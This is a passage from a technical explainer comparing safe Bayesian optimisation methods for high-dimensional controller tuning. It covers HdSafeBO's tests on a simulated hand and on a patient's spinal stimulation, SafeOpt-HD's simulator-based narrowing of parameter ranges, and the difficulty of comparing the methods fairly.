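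In another simulation, a hand with 55 muscles had to turn a bottle upright and hold it. A controller that combines 65 sensor values into 55 muscle signals has 3,575 parameters. PCA on recorded muscle activity reduced the 55 signals to five patterns and the parameters to 325. The safety function was based on the bottle's landing speed. No competing method improved the result in the original space, and those that worked in the reduced space were slower than HdSafeBO and tested more unsafe controllers.

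The researchers also used the method on a paraplegic patient with an electrode array implanted at the spinal cord. Each stimulation had 17 settings, which they converted into an image of the electric field. A neural network then compressed the image to 16 numbers. Starting from 132 configurations based on clinical knowledge, they ran 504 further trials over a month. Control improved for seven of eight target muscles. Three configurations were unsafe because they caused large leg movements, but none caused pain or injury.

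The patient experiment had three unsafe trials in 504, a much lower rate than in the simulation with 1,000 inputs. But clinical knowledge had already restricted the range of stimulations, so the experiment does not show how safe the algorithm would be without that restriction. Wei and colleagues warn that the method may make more unsafe decisions on a completely unexplored problem.

### Narrowing the range with a simulator

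SafeOpt-HD uses simulation to narrow the parameter ranges before searching on the real system. If simulation reduces each of six ranges to a third of its width, a grid with the same spacing has about 118,000 candidates instead of 86 million.

Removing candidates cannot make a safe algorithm unsafe if it still certifies the remaining ones from real measurements. If it also uses simulated scores as evidence of safety, an error in the simulator can lead to an unsafe flight. In either case, the narrowed range might exclude the best real setting or cut off the only safe path to it. The engineer must also keep the seed inside the range.

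### Comparing the methods

The table leaves out additive kernels and SafeOpt-HD's narrowing step because they change the model or the range and need another algorithm to do the search. "Intervals correct" means the GP's confidence intervals contain the true function. A fixed β does not guarantee this.

| Method | Needs L | Needs B or a chosen β | Needs a grid | Safety guarantee | Exploration guarantee | Tested dimension |
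|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle swarms | No | Yes | No | If intervals correct | None | 6 and 10, in the LineBO tests |
| Auxiliary optimisation | No | Yes, β = 3 on hardware | No | If intervals correct | None | 3 simulated; 4 gains and a step length on hardware |
| SafeLineBO | Yes, with the original SafeOpt | Yes | Only along each line | SafeOpt's, on every line | Depends on the shape of the safe set | 10 simulated; up to 40 reported for the laser |
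| LoS-GP-UCB | Yes, and a noise limit | β affects only the search | No | Certain if L and the noise limit are valid | None | 10 simulated |
| HdSafeBO | No | Yes, β from α | No, but a list of candidates in the box | Probability α per trial, if the GP and the distances are right | None | 1,000 and 3,575 simulated, both after compression; 17 settings in a patient |

The dimensions in the last column don't rank the methods, because the test conditions differed. HdSafeBO was tested on 1,000 inputs with 40 active directions and was allowed to make unsafe trials. LoS-GP-UCB had to avoid every unsafe trial, but it was given the true Lipschitz constant.

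Tests on the same functions can have noise levels too different for their results to be compared. Fiedler and colleagues used the same three basic test functions as Kirschner and colleagues, but with a noise level of 0.01, whereas Kirschner and colleagues' LineBO tests used normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. With that much noise, an engineer using LoS-GP-UCB might set E to 0.6. In the earlier ten-parameter example, with a true score of 0.4 and a threshold of 0.2, a reading would then have to be at least 0.8 to certify anything beyond the starting point. A reading that high occurs about once in 44 trials. SafeLineBO can average repeated readings instead, but it needs a valid β to do so safely.

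Stenger and colleagues call the lack of standard test problems a significant gap in Bayesian optimisation for control, and have begun a shared collection of tuning tasks. They also report that Menn and colleagues applied the Lipschitz-based approach to a car's steering controller in 2024, extending it beyond synthetic functions. A fair comparison of the methods in the table would have to use the same seed, noise and number of trials for each, and count unsafe trials as well as the final score. It would also have to limit each method to constants that an engineer could have justified beforehand.
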